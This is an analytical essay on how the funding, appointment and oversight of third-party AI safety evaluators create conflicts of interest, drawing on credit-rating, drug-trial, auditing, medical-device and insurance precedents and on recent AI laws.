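Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. They once charged the investors who used the ratings, but later charged the issuers, the companies and governments that sell the bonds. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in 1974. For four years, issuers paid Moody's while investors still paid S&P for ratings of the same bonds.

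Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared S&P's rating of each bond with Moody's. S&P's ratings were lower while it still charged investors, but they rose after it began charging issuers, and the difference disappeared. The ratings rose only for bonds that promised higher fees, which gave S&P more to gain from leniency, or bonds from weaker borrowers, who needed leniency more. A general change in S&P's methods would not obviously have produced that pattern.

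Still, nobody assigned the payment models at random, and whatever persuaded S&P to change its model might also have changed how it judged bonds. Jiang and colleagues also compared one agency's opinion with another's, so they could not tell which agency was right. S&P may have been too harsh when investors paid. Investors also have a stake in the rating, since someone about to buy a bond would like a low rating to push the price down, while someone who already holds it would like a high one.

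The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, argues that ratings paid for by issuers give a stronger and less biased signal than ratings paid for by investors or sponsored by governments. Part of its evidence is that in the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, even among mortgage securities, those with better ratings defaulted less often. But this shows only that the agencies ranked the securities in roughly the right order, which they could have done while rating all of them too generously. Duflo and colleagues mention a later comparison, by Strobl and Xia, in which an agency paid by issuers and an agency paid by investors rated the same companies. Their ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake, which fits the findings from the 1970s.

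Medicine offers far more cases, though again without random assignment. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed research on whether studies of drugs and medical devices come out differently when the manufacturer pays. The review was for Cochrane, an international network that pools medical evidence. Industry-funded studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable conclusion, according to The Medical Republic's *More reasons to question drug-funded research*. If 50 of every 100 independent studies reported that the product worked, about 64 of every 100 industry-funded ones would. Reports of harm did not appear to differ.

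The review found that standard checks for bias could not account for the better results in company-sponsored drug trials. A company might pay for trials of the drugs it has most reason to believe in, in which case the better results would be deserved. It might also compare its drug with a weak alternative, a fault that could go unnoticed in an otherwise well-run trial. The review also does not establish how much sponsored studies exaggerate a drug's benefits. WONCA's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes* notes that 19 of the 75 papers reviewed looked at the size of the effect, but their data differed too much to combine.

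In sponsored drug studies, the conclusions agreed with the studies' own results less often than in independent ones. The ratio was 0.83, so if results and conclusions matched in 90 of every 100 independent studies, they would match in about 75 of every 100 sponsored ones. This figure comes from only six papers, and the true ratio might be as high as 0.98, which would be a very small difference. But a good choice of drugs can't easily explain this finding, because it is about how researchers described data they already had. Readers can catch such a mismatch by reading the results, a check they lose when a developer removes the evidence from an AI evaluator's report and leaves the conclusion.

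### Donations and fees in AI evaluation

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said of AI evaluators that "the problem, as always, is money" in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Most of the evaluators are nonprofits, and they have not settled on a source of income.

METR is funded mainly by donations. Its listed supporters include The Audacious Project (a funding programme at the conference organiser TED), foundations such as Pew and Packard, wealthy individuals, and UK AISI. A contract to advise the European AI Office provides a small part of its income. METR refuses company money and also turns down donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. It does accept free tokens, the units in which developers meter the use of their models. Donors could perhaps pay for METR's use of public models, but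 only the developers can supply unreleased ones.

Even when an arbiter refuses a fee, the developer keeps other kinds of control. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the account before publication.

Apollo Research argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators deserve fair pay and that evaluation should follow the model of larger, established industries. Until a better mechanism exists, it generally charges clients a fair market price. It refuses work if the payment depends on the outcome, and it takes no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company do not take part in evaluating it.

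An evaluator with fee income can survive the loss of a donor, and it need not share a donor's view of what deserves testing. Apollo Research has relied on donors, including for a grant of $2,178,700 recommended by Open Philanthropy, then the largest donor in the field. Even so, Apollo's *18 Month Update* (2024) reported that its leaders were spending a lot of their time on fundraising and that it was still looking for donors who would commit seven-figure sums every year.

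OpenAI writes in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or in credits for its models, because it wants their work to be well funded. It says that some assessors decline and that no payment depends on the result.

A rule against result-based fees rules out the crudest bargain, and the old system in Gujarat shows that it is worth having, since plants there could make payment conditional on what the report said. But an evaluator on a flat fee can still hope for the next contract. Auditors under Gujarat's new arrangement could neither win nor lose a plant's business by pleasing it. Apollo can, and so can any evaluator whose client decides whether to renew. (The contracts from which OpenAI published excerpts refer to the assessor as the "Supplier".)

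In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a type of American company that may make profits for its owners while pursuing a declared public purpose. It expected demand for its work to outgrow what a nonprofit could supply. It raised money from investors and set up a separate arm to sell tools that monitor AI agents, initially to companies at the frontier of building or using them. Its customers may include developers whose models it evaluates. Apollo's published rules mention grants and investments from such companies but not sales of products to them.

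To protect its purpose, Apollo reserved one of its three board seats for a director independent of the company and its funders, and will reserve a second if the board grows to six. The first independent director is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. He has a mandate to put the mission ahead of other considerations, but the other two members can outvote him.

### Evaluators with other business at stake

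Anthropic chose Accenture, a global consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leading the work. Anthropic will pay for the work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture had already set up a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025.

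Accenture is large enough to do without the evaluation fee, which by DeAngelo's reasoning should make it harder to influence than a small firm. The partnership weakens that argument, because if the joint group earns money by helping customers adopt Claude, Accenture would lose business from those customers after a damaging verdict on Claude. The arrangement is also in tension with Anthropic's own criteria. In October 2026 the company said that evaluators should be truly independent, with no shares in it and no financial or operational dependence on it, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Whether Accenture meets that standard depends on how much business counts as dependence.

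A group of evaluators proposed a stricter rule in a 2026 open letter. According to Tom's Guide, they argued that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the developer it assesses. There is a precedent in financial auditing. Arthur Andersen earned millions of dollars consulting for Enron while auditing its accounts, and American law now restricts which other services an auditor may sell to a company it audits.

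The letter's rule would still allow ordinary evaluation fees. It would probably exclude Accenture from judging Anthropic, and would raise a question about Apollo if a developer became a major customer for its monitoring tools. Specialist evaluators would gain from a rule that keeps consulting firms out of their market. Their interest doesn't make the rule wrong, but it is a reason to define "significant" in a way that applies equally to a consultancy's partnership and a small evaluator's software sales.

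Goodfire's tie to OpenAI is different. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report in the technology publication The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire's owners value something more than a quick sale. But OpenAI may return with a better offer, and the owners would have that in mind when deciding what to publish about OpenAI's models. This might do no harm if Goodfire were only a contractor, but OpenAI presents it as an independent assessor.

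### When the developer owns the test

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, published a set of very hard mathematics problems called FrontierMath in November 2024. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of them. Epoch disclosed only after that announcement that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems complained that nobody had told them.

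OpenAI owned the problems it had commissioned and could see most of them and their solutions. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the arrangement earlier and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. He also said OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train its models on the material. Epoch then published an account of who owned what, promised to be open with future contributors about funding and access, and prepared a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.

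The dispute produced no proof that OpenAI had misused the problems, but outsiders had no good way to rule it out, and a footnote about funding would not have changed that. The separate set of problems was a more useful fix because it let Epoch check a model's score on questions whose answers the developer did not have. FrontierMath measures mathematical skill rather than danger, but a developer that commissioned a test of its models' hacking ability on the same terms would also have the answers to that safety test.

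### Donors with stakes in the developers

An evaluator that refuses company money may still rely on people who own part of a company. The unsigned essay *Who Funds the Watchdogs* describes several such cases. Its totals are unreliable. For example, it gives $336 million as one donor's spending on AI safety in one place and on all causes in another. The individual ties it describes are therefore more useful than the shares of funding it calculates.

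Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021 and has an observer's seat on its board. According to the essay, he is also the main funder of SaferAI, which grades AI companies on how they manage risk. Anthropic has consistently come first in these grades, and one of its researchers sits on SaferAI's advisory board and has commented on the grading method.

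SaferAI has also marked Anthropic down three times, from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5, and the essay takes this as a sign that the grades are not simply friendly. That is fair, but it answers only part of the worry, because an investor in Anthropic might not mind a low mark if every rival's is lower. Anthropic may deserve its ranking, and nothing in the essay shows that Tallinn influenced the grades. The essay says SaferAI has not published a policy on conflicts of interest, and publishing one would make the question easier to settle.

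Tallinn also backs the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has recommended some of the donations METR received. METR's rule on donors therefore excludes employees of AI companies but not investors in them. METR has so many supporters that losing one would hardly threaten it, and having many sources of income probably protects it better than the rule does.

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, has a more personal connection to Anthropic. One of its founders, Holden Karnofsky, joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025 and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* looked for signs that his job had affected Coefficient Giving's grants and found none. In a field with few large donors, though, an evaluator might hesitate to offend Anthropic even if nobody at Coefficient Giving would mind.

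The amounts may soon be much larger. In January 2026 Anthropic's seven co-founders pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, most of which is presumably company shares. They named no recipients. METR could not accept a direct gift from any of them while they work at Anthropic. If the money first went into a fund with many contributors, METR would find it harder to decide whose money it was taking.

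A donor's convictions and investments can favor different findings. Someone who fears an AI catastrophe and owns part of a developer might welcome findings that AI is dangerous and that this developer is more careful than its competitors. Checking only for leniency would miss the bias toward finding danger. A better test is whether an evaluator uses the same threshold for the donor's company as for its competitors.

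### A common fund, a levy or an endowment

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that the leading developers pay into a common fund. Each might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. The paper estimates this contribution at $10 million to $50 million for a large company, similar to what a big American firm pays for its financial audit. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. Assessors could work on a company only for a set period and would have a protected way to report interference.

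Under this plan, no developer could reward or punish an assessor by giving or withholding the next contract. The plan comes close to two of the four changes in Gujarat, the central pool and the loss of the client's right to choose. Assessors would also no longer have to convince a donor each year that their subject is important.

The dependence on developers' money would move from the assessors to the fund. Suppose four companies contributed $10 million, $20 million, $40 million and $50 million a year. The largest would supply 42% of the money, and if contributions were voluntary, its threat to leave would alarm everyone whose salary came from the fund. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum convene the founding members and provide the first money, which would give the developers a strong say in how the fund began. Assessors would also have one main customer instead of several,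 so an assessor the fund's managers disliked would have few others to work for.

A compulsory levy would stop developers from threatening to leave. Parliament or Congress could fix the rate in law for several years, and developers would pay whether or not they liked the last report. The arbiter would still depend on the government, which could change the rate, appoint friendly managers or respond to lobbying. Having government and industry each pay half would reduce some of that risk, as they do for the Health Effects Institute, an American body that studies air pollution. Compulsion alone was not enough in Gujarat, where audits had been compulsory since 1996 but the reports were still false as long as the plants hired the auditors.

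An arbiter with an endowment could live on investment returns and would not have to raise money every year. Redwood Research's finances show why that would be attractive. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Redwood's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. Savings kept it going, but its assets dropped from $12 million to $6.5 million in two years. To cover $2.9 million a year from returns of 4%, it would need an endowment of about $72 million. At the same rate, an arbiter that spends $20 million a year would need $500 million, as much as a company at the top of Koivula and Tlaie's range would pay into their fund over ten years.

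The people most likely to give such a sum have made much of their money from technology, and some of them from AI. If they gave shares in a developer, the arbiter would own part of the company it was judging until it sold the shares. The donor would also probably choose the first trustees, who would choose their successors, so the donor's outlook could persist long after the donor could no longer withdraw the money.

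An endowed arbiter can also become careless or partisan without losing any income. Drawing on the Gujarat trial, the trustees could set aside part of each assessor's pay and release it according to how closely the results matched those of a second team. This would work only for tests that another team can repeat.

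## Who chooses the arbiter and checks its work

Even when the fee is fixed, a developer can decide which arbiter to hire and whether to hire it again. Suppose a developer makes one false safety claim every year. Half of the available arbiters catch 80% of false claims and the other half catch 40%. All of them are honest and charge the same. The developer keeps an arbiter that clears its claim and otherwise picks a new one at random. In the long run, it will spend two-thirds of its years with one of the weaker arbiters, even though it never tried to find one. Arbiters who notice the pattern also have a reason to become more lenient.

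Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared auditing in nine high-risk industries and sorted auditors by who appoints them. Auditors chosen by the company they audit tend to be lenient so that it will choose them again, while those appointed by a public body have to compete on quality. The researchers drew these idealised types from earlier research and did not measure how well each kind performs. They also warn that many publicly appointed auditors have conflicts of interest, for instance because they sell consulting as well.

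### Enron and the reforms of 2002

Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron for sixteen years. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. In early 2001 Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client and noted that its fees might grow to $100 million a year. Carl Bass, one of the specialists Andersen's audit teams consulted on hard questions, had objected to some of Enron's accounting. Enron complained about him, and in March 2001 Andersen took him off Enron's affairs. Because Enron could choose its auditor, it was able to get a single reviewer removed without changing firms.

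In November 2001 Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits by almost $600 million over four years, and it filed for bankruptcy in December. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice after its staff destroyed Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but Andersen had lost its clients long before.

Andersen audited more than two thousand other public companies. By DeAngelo's argument about large firms, it should have feared exposure much more than losing Enron. But the career of the partner in charge of the Enron audit depended on that one account, which is the position Moore and colleagues described.

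Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which changed four things about the audits of companies listed on American stock exchanges.

**Appointment.** The auditor now answers to an audit committee of board members who have no other paid role in the company. The committee hires the auditor, sets its fee and settles its disagreements with management. Before 2002, the managers whose accounts were being audited usually made these decisions in practice. Managers still have some influence. *Management Influence on Auditor Selection* (Dhaliwal, Lamoreaux and colleagues, 2015) found that companies still tended to pick audit firms where their executives had once worked.

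An AI developer could copy this reform by having independent directors choose its evaluators. That would help against a manager who wants to rush out a release. Directors who represent shareholders want the auditor to find fraud, because shareholders are among the main victims of false accounts. But much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who own no shares in the developer, and an audit committee does not represent them.

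**Consulting.** An auditor may no longer keep a client's books, design its financial systems, value its assets or sell it several other services. It may still give tax advice if the client's audit committee approves. The evidence for this ban is weaker than the Enron story suggests. *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) found more signs of manipulated profits at companies that bought more of these services from their auditors. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found no significant link between these fees and how readily auditors warned that a client might fail. The ban may still be worthwhile because it helps auditors appear independent.

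The partner who leads an audit and the partner who reviews it must both hand it over after five years, but their firm can stay indefinitely. A new partner has less reason to defend old concessions, which addresses the slide from small favours to large ones that Moore and colleagues described, but the firm still wants to keep the client. In 2014 the European Union went further and required most listed companies to change audit firms after ten years, with extensions in some cases. The false reports under Gujarat's old three-year limit showed that rotating firms is not enough by itself.

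**Inspection.** The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit funded by compulsory fees on listed companies and brokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, appoints the board's five members. The board inspects the largest audit firms every year and the smaller ones at least every three years. Inspectors read the auditor's working papers to check whether the auditor gathered enough evidence for its opinion. They do not repeat the audit, so an inspection is a weaker check than the second measurement in Gujarat.

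### Whether inspection improved audits

Some countries refused to let the PCAOB inspect auditors on their territory. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) used this difference to compare the auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. Auditors the PCAOB could inspect warned more often that a client might not survive and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. However, countries that refused inspections may differ from the others in other ways that affect audits. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) avoided that problem by using the gradual start of inspections inside the United States. Share prices reacted more strongly to unexpected profits and losses after inspections began, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more.

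After twenty years of inspections, the PCAOB still finds many poor audits. The auditor lacked sufficient evidence for its opinion in 46% of the audits inspectors reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. At the American arms of the four largest firms, the rate fell from 26% to 20%. The inspectors deliberately pick risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. A deficiency means that the auditor had not done enough to know whether the accounts were right, though they may have been.

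Between 2015 and 2017, PCAOB employees gave people at KPMG, one of the four largest firms, confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect. One of these employees was looking for a job at KPMG. The firm used the lists to improve its paperwork before the inspectors arrived, and in 2019 it paid $50 million to settle the SEC's case. An organization that evaluates AI models could prepare in the same way if it knew which of its tests an overseer would repeat.

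Politicians can also weaken the overseer. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its work to the SEC. The provision failed in the Senate because the parliamentarian ruled that it did not belong in a budget bill. The board's chair left that July, and the SEC later approved a 2026 budget for the board about 9% below the previous year's. Supporters of abolition call the board an expensive duplicate of the SEC. The board's defenders answer that the SEC lacks the staff to inspect audits and depends on Congress for its annual budget.

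### Competing certifiers and the PIP implants

European rules for medical devices relied on private certifiers called notified bodies. National governments approved these certifiers, and a manufacturer could choose and pay any of them in Europe with the right approval. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) chose TÜV Rheinland, a German firm, to certify its breast implants. PIP filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. Several hundred thousand women around the world received PIP implants before French inspectors discovered the substitution in 2010.

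TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. It never had an implant tested, and it never examined PIP's business records, which could have shown that the company was buying far too little medical gel for the number of implants it sold. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but had to take all necessary steps if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The German courts rejected Schmitt's claim. In France, after years of contradictory judgments, the Paris Court of Appeal found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

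TÜV Rheinland maintained that PIP had deceived it, and PIP's founder went to prison for fraud. The case is therefore better evidence about weak duties than about bribery or deliberate leniency. But the two problems are connected, because a certifier that voluntarily tests implants and makes unannounced visits costs more and annoys its clients, who can go to a competitor that does only what the law requires. In 2012 reporters from the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and the *Daily Telegraph* posed as the makers of a dangerous hip implant and found certifiers in several countries willing to help it onto the market.

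The EU's 2017 reform requires notified bodies to visit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples. Manufacturers still choose their notified body, but because the reform raised the minimum checks for all of them, a careful one loses less business to its competitors.

### Shares, jobs and friendships

Andersen's ties to Enron were mostly commercial, but in AI the more awkward ties are often personal. An arbiter who used to work for a developer may still own $5 million of its shares. If an adverse verdict lowered the company's value by 2%, the arbiter would lose $100,000, and might gain from an equally harsh verdict on a competitor. Past employment can also leave an arbiter loyal to a company or resentful of it, and an arbiter who hopes for a job later has a reason to be agreeable now.

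In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose barring lead auditors from directly owning shares in the developer and requiring them to disclose indirect interests, such as a stake in a fund that holds those shares. Other members of the team could keep their shares if they disclosed them. The paper's reason is that many experts own such shares, so a total ban might leave too few people to do the work. Former employees of a private company may also be unable to sell at short notice.

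The same paper recommends cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. If a long period would exclude too many people, a recent employee could work on one narrow technical question under a lead auditor with no such tie. A company might then appoint a respectable lead auditor as a front while the former employee does the real work. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing.

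They would also stop an audit firm from depending too heavily on one client. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees, but the paper says frontier AI may need a higher one because there are so few developers. If an evaluator's income came equally from five developers, each would account for 20%. To bring each developer's share below 15%, the evaluator would have to earn more than a quarter of its income elsewhere, and to bring it below 10%, more than half.

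The rules are stricter for audits meant to provide more certainty. At the lowest of the paper's four levels, evaluators would mainly have to disclose their conflicts of interest. At the third level, someone other than the developer would have to fund the audit, and an oversight body would see the full report and could inspect the audit itself. At the highest level, several separately chosen teams would check the same company.

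AEF-1 is a standard that the AI Evaluator Forum recommends for contracts between developers and evaluators. Brundage and colleagues describe it as the first set of standards for evaluating frontier AI. Evaluators who follow it disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer, and do not accept payment that depends on the result. They also choose their own methods and measures instead of just confirming those the company has picked. Because the standard is voluntary, a developer can still hire an evaluator who ignores it.

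The people who write such rules also have financial ties. Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company help fund AVERI, where Brundage works, according to Kahn. Fathom campaigns for laws that would create work for private verifiers, and the AI Underwriting Company, which works on insurance for AI, could use the verifiers' reports. AVERI also takes donations from current and former employees of AI companies, but not from executives. Brundage described these donors as people who "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. METR refuses gifts from current employees, but AVERI has less need of such a rule because it does not carry out audits.

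### Whether METR is independent of Anthropic

In September 2026 SE Gyges argued that METR is not independent of Anthropic. METR has disclosed ties to AI companies that give the charge some basis, including free use of their products and close personal relationships with some of their staff. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, an essay by someone at the campaign group ControlAI, makes a similar complaint about the whole field. It accuses evaluation organisations of claiming to be independent of AI companies when they are not, and of shifting the burden of proof away from those companies.

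The best argument against banning all such ties is that the field is so small that a ban would exclude most of the people who could do the work. An outsider with no ties might also be easier for a developer to mislead. A strict rule could therefore make an arbiter less likely to find anything, even if it made the arbiter more likely to report what it found.

This reply justifies using people with ties to the developer, but not giving them the final decision. A friend of the developer's staff can help design a test of a model's hacking ability while someone else draws the conclusions. The shortage is also less severe for some tasks. Checking whether a company followed its own release procedure requires skill with records and interviews, which auditors from other industries have.

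METR's record offers some reassurance. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February 2026 report, METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. That verdict should carry extra weight with readers who suspect METR of favouring Anthropic. But it is only one case, and criticising an argument does not prove that METR would risk its access over a finding that delayed an important model.

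Rules about shareholdings and employment barely address friendships. Financial auditing has strict rules for spouses and dependants, but a regulator cannot sensibly forbid people in a small profession from knowing each other. A register of affiliations would at least let outsiders see when everyone on a team has close ties to the same company. A developer's critics could then ask for another member.

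### Who chooses and who oversees under the new rules

Illinois has gone furthest among American states. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires large developers to have an independent third party audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). California and New York ask developers only to describe how they use outside assessors, which Latham & Watkins call a "self-described policy commitment" in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The Illinois audits begin in 2028 and test whether a developer has followed the law, not whether its model is safe.

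The developer hires the auditor. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the two must have no financial ties other than the fee, which must not depend on the findings. Read strictly, this would rule out a consultancy that has a joint business with the developer, as Accenture has with Anthropic. The audit report goes to Illinois's emergency agency and its attorney general, who can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to a summary by Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments. Those penalties give the developer a reason to comply, but it can still drop the auditor after an unfavourable report.

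California's SB 813, passed in September, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" (the enacted text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). The agency must also create procedures for suspending or removing these organizations, including for conflicts of interest. A verifier may charge the company it assesses market-rate fees but must not depend on it operationally. Developers don't have to use a verifier, and the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who sponsored the bill, describes the framework as voluntary and flexible.

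Under SB 813 as enacted, a court may consider an audit, but the audit does not settle the case or protect the developer from lawsuits. Some older accounts of the bill describe a different proposal, in which a verifier's approval would have given the developer that protection. Without it, a developer has less to gain from a lenient verdict.

AB 1405 regulates the auditors themselves. From 2029 only people on a state register may sell or perform audits of the controls that AI companies need to comply with state law, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A test of a model's abilities that a developer orders voluntarily would probably fall outside that definition. Registered auditors may not:

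- take on an audit if a financial, business, employment or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence;
- judge a system that they helped to design or run for the client;
- look for a job with the client during the audit;
- assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit as the client's employee in the previous twelve months.

The ban on judging one's own work would bar an evaluator from auditing a monitoring system it had sold to the developer. The employment rule has a larger gap, since an auditor can apply for a job with the client as soon as the audit is finished. Earlier drafts barred auditors from joining the client for twelve months after an audit, but the legislature dropped that ban. Licensed accountants are also exempt from the law's independence rules if they follow their profession's own. The state can investigate complaints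 against other auditors and remove them from the register, while complaints against accountants go to the Board of Accountancy. The law does not provide for routine inspections like the PCAOB's.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require the largest developers to use federally licensed verifiers. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* that the bill would create a market for outside expertise, so that the public no longer depends on companies to disclose their own failures. Both are promoting their own model, since Freedman runs Fathom and Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, developed the idea of licensed private regulators. Fathom favours compulsory verification of catastrophic risks in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, but it concedes that a competitive market suits voluntary schemes better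 and leaves open whether there should be a single verifier.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show they meet their duties under the AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models. They may skip this if a model is at least as safe as one that has already been assessed, or if they searched early and failed to find a qualified evaluator. The developer runs the search, so it both chooses the evaluator and first judges whether anyone suitable exists.

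| Rule | Must the developer use an arbiter? | Who chooses the arbiter? | Who checks the arbiter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813, California | No | The developer | A state agency, which can withdraw its designation |
| AB 1405, California | No, but auditors must register from 2029 | The client | The same agency, or the accountancy board for accountants |
| SB 315, Illinois | Yes, every year from 2028 | The developer | The state receives the audit reports |
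| FRONTIER Act, federal bill | Yes, for the largest developers | The developer, among licensed verifiers | Federal overseers |
| EU code of practice | Signatories only, with exceptions | The developer | The EU's AI Office supervises the developer |

All five leave the choice with the developer and rely on licensing, disclosure or penalties instead. The Gujarat trial took the choice away from those being audited, and Koivula and Tlaie propose doing the same through a common fund. Brundage and colleagues also recommend an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that could revoke an arbiter's accreditation. The research on inspection gives reason to expect some benefit from such a body, provided it can see the evaluators' evidence and has staff who understand it.

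### Insurance instead of hired auditors

Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, doubts that licensing can fix the problem. Gabriel Weil, a law professor and senior fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, which republished the essay, is also one of the many co-authors of *Frontier AI Auditing*. He argues that verifiers competing for developers' business will become lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before 2008. To prevent this, the government would need experts who can second-guess the verifiers' technical judgments, but the usual argument for private verifiers is that the government lacks such experts.

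Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance. Insurers would want accurate assessments, because they have to pay the claims if they underestimate a risk and lose customers to competitors if they overestimate it. They could hire the same specialists a verifier would use, keep checking for as long as the policy ran, and refuse to renew it unless the developer repaired a fault. The government would set the minimum cover and make sure insurers could pay, neither of which requires judging an AI model.

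Weil's main precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing company that fire insurers backed in 1894, when electricity was new and dangerous. Manufacturers pay for its tests today, and Weil thinks the arrangement still works because the people who buy an appliance are the ones it might injure. With AI, much of the danger falls on people who didn't buy the product. Car insurers offer a closer parallel, since they pay for injuries to third parties and fund an institute that rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians.

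The plan depends on the courts. If the law does not hold a developer liable for a harm, the insurer has nothing to pay and no reason to prevent it. Weil and Arnold (2025) warned California's policy advisers in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance probably won't work without liability. Insurers also don't automatically become good inspectors. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that insurance against cyberattacks took about twenty years to mature and never developed the means to verify customers' security. Insurers learned to price the risk but not to reduce it. CSIS adds that they often cannot tell which AI models their customers run or whether the promised controls exist. Compulsory insurance would give them more bargaining power to find out, but they would still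 lack the tests to do so.

Catastrophes are a harder problem. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, and the developer's policy pays at most $10 billion. The expected damage to the public is $1 billion a year, but the insurer's expected loss is only $10 million. A precaution that halves that chance would be worth $500 million a year to the public and $5 million to the insurer. If the checks needed to enforce it cost $20 million a year, the insurer would lose money by insisting on them.

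The insurer would also learn little from experience. At those odds, an insurer that ignored the danger entirely would have a 99% chance of going ten years without a claim. It could undercut a careful competitor all that time, giving the developer a strong reason to choose it. An insurer that is too optimistic about ordinary losses soon loses money on claims, but with the rarest losses that is unlikely, so developers can shop for a low premium much as they might shop for a favourable opinion.

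Weil accepts that premiums will not reflect the risk of losses far beyond an insurer's means, because an insurer facing such a loss has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones, with public oversight of the risks that premiums leave out. This brings back part of the difficulty he found in licensing, since someone in government would have to recognise a bad assessment of a catastrophic risk. That task is narrower than licensing every verifier, but it covers the most important dangers.

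He also suggests that every developer could be required to pay a share after a catastrophe that any one of them caused, as owners of American nuclear reactors are after an accident. This would make more money available for compensation and give each company a reason to watch the others. The government could cover losses beyond that, as it does for terrorism insurance, where total payments are capped at $100 billion a year. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, so the same cap would cover less than 1% of a comparable disaster. Congress could raise the cap, but the more the government pays, the less the insurer has to lose by being careless.

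Weil's better answer is that many precautions work against both small and large harms. An insurer worried about ordinary claims would want developers to protect their models from theft, contain them during tests and monitor AI agents. The breach at Hugging Face involved failures of this kind, and a company could claim for the damage. There is less overlap for a model that might help somebody build a biological weapon. An insurer might have no small losses to learn from first, and a precaution specific to that danger might not reduce ordinary claims.

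Another proposal, in AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, is for developers to pay for catastrophe bonds, whose investors would lose their money if a specified disaster happened. Developers would pay less if an index based on standard, independent assessments of their practices rated them safer. The bonds could add capital that insurers do not have. The index would work like a credit rating, with evaluators such as METR and Apollo supplying the expertise, but someone would still have to choose its compilers and check their work.

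## What the arbiter may see and publish

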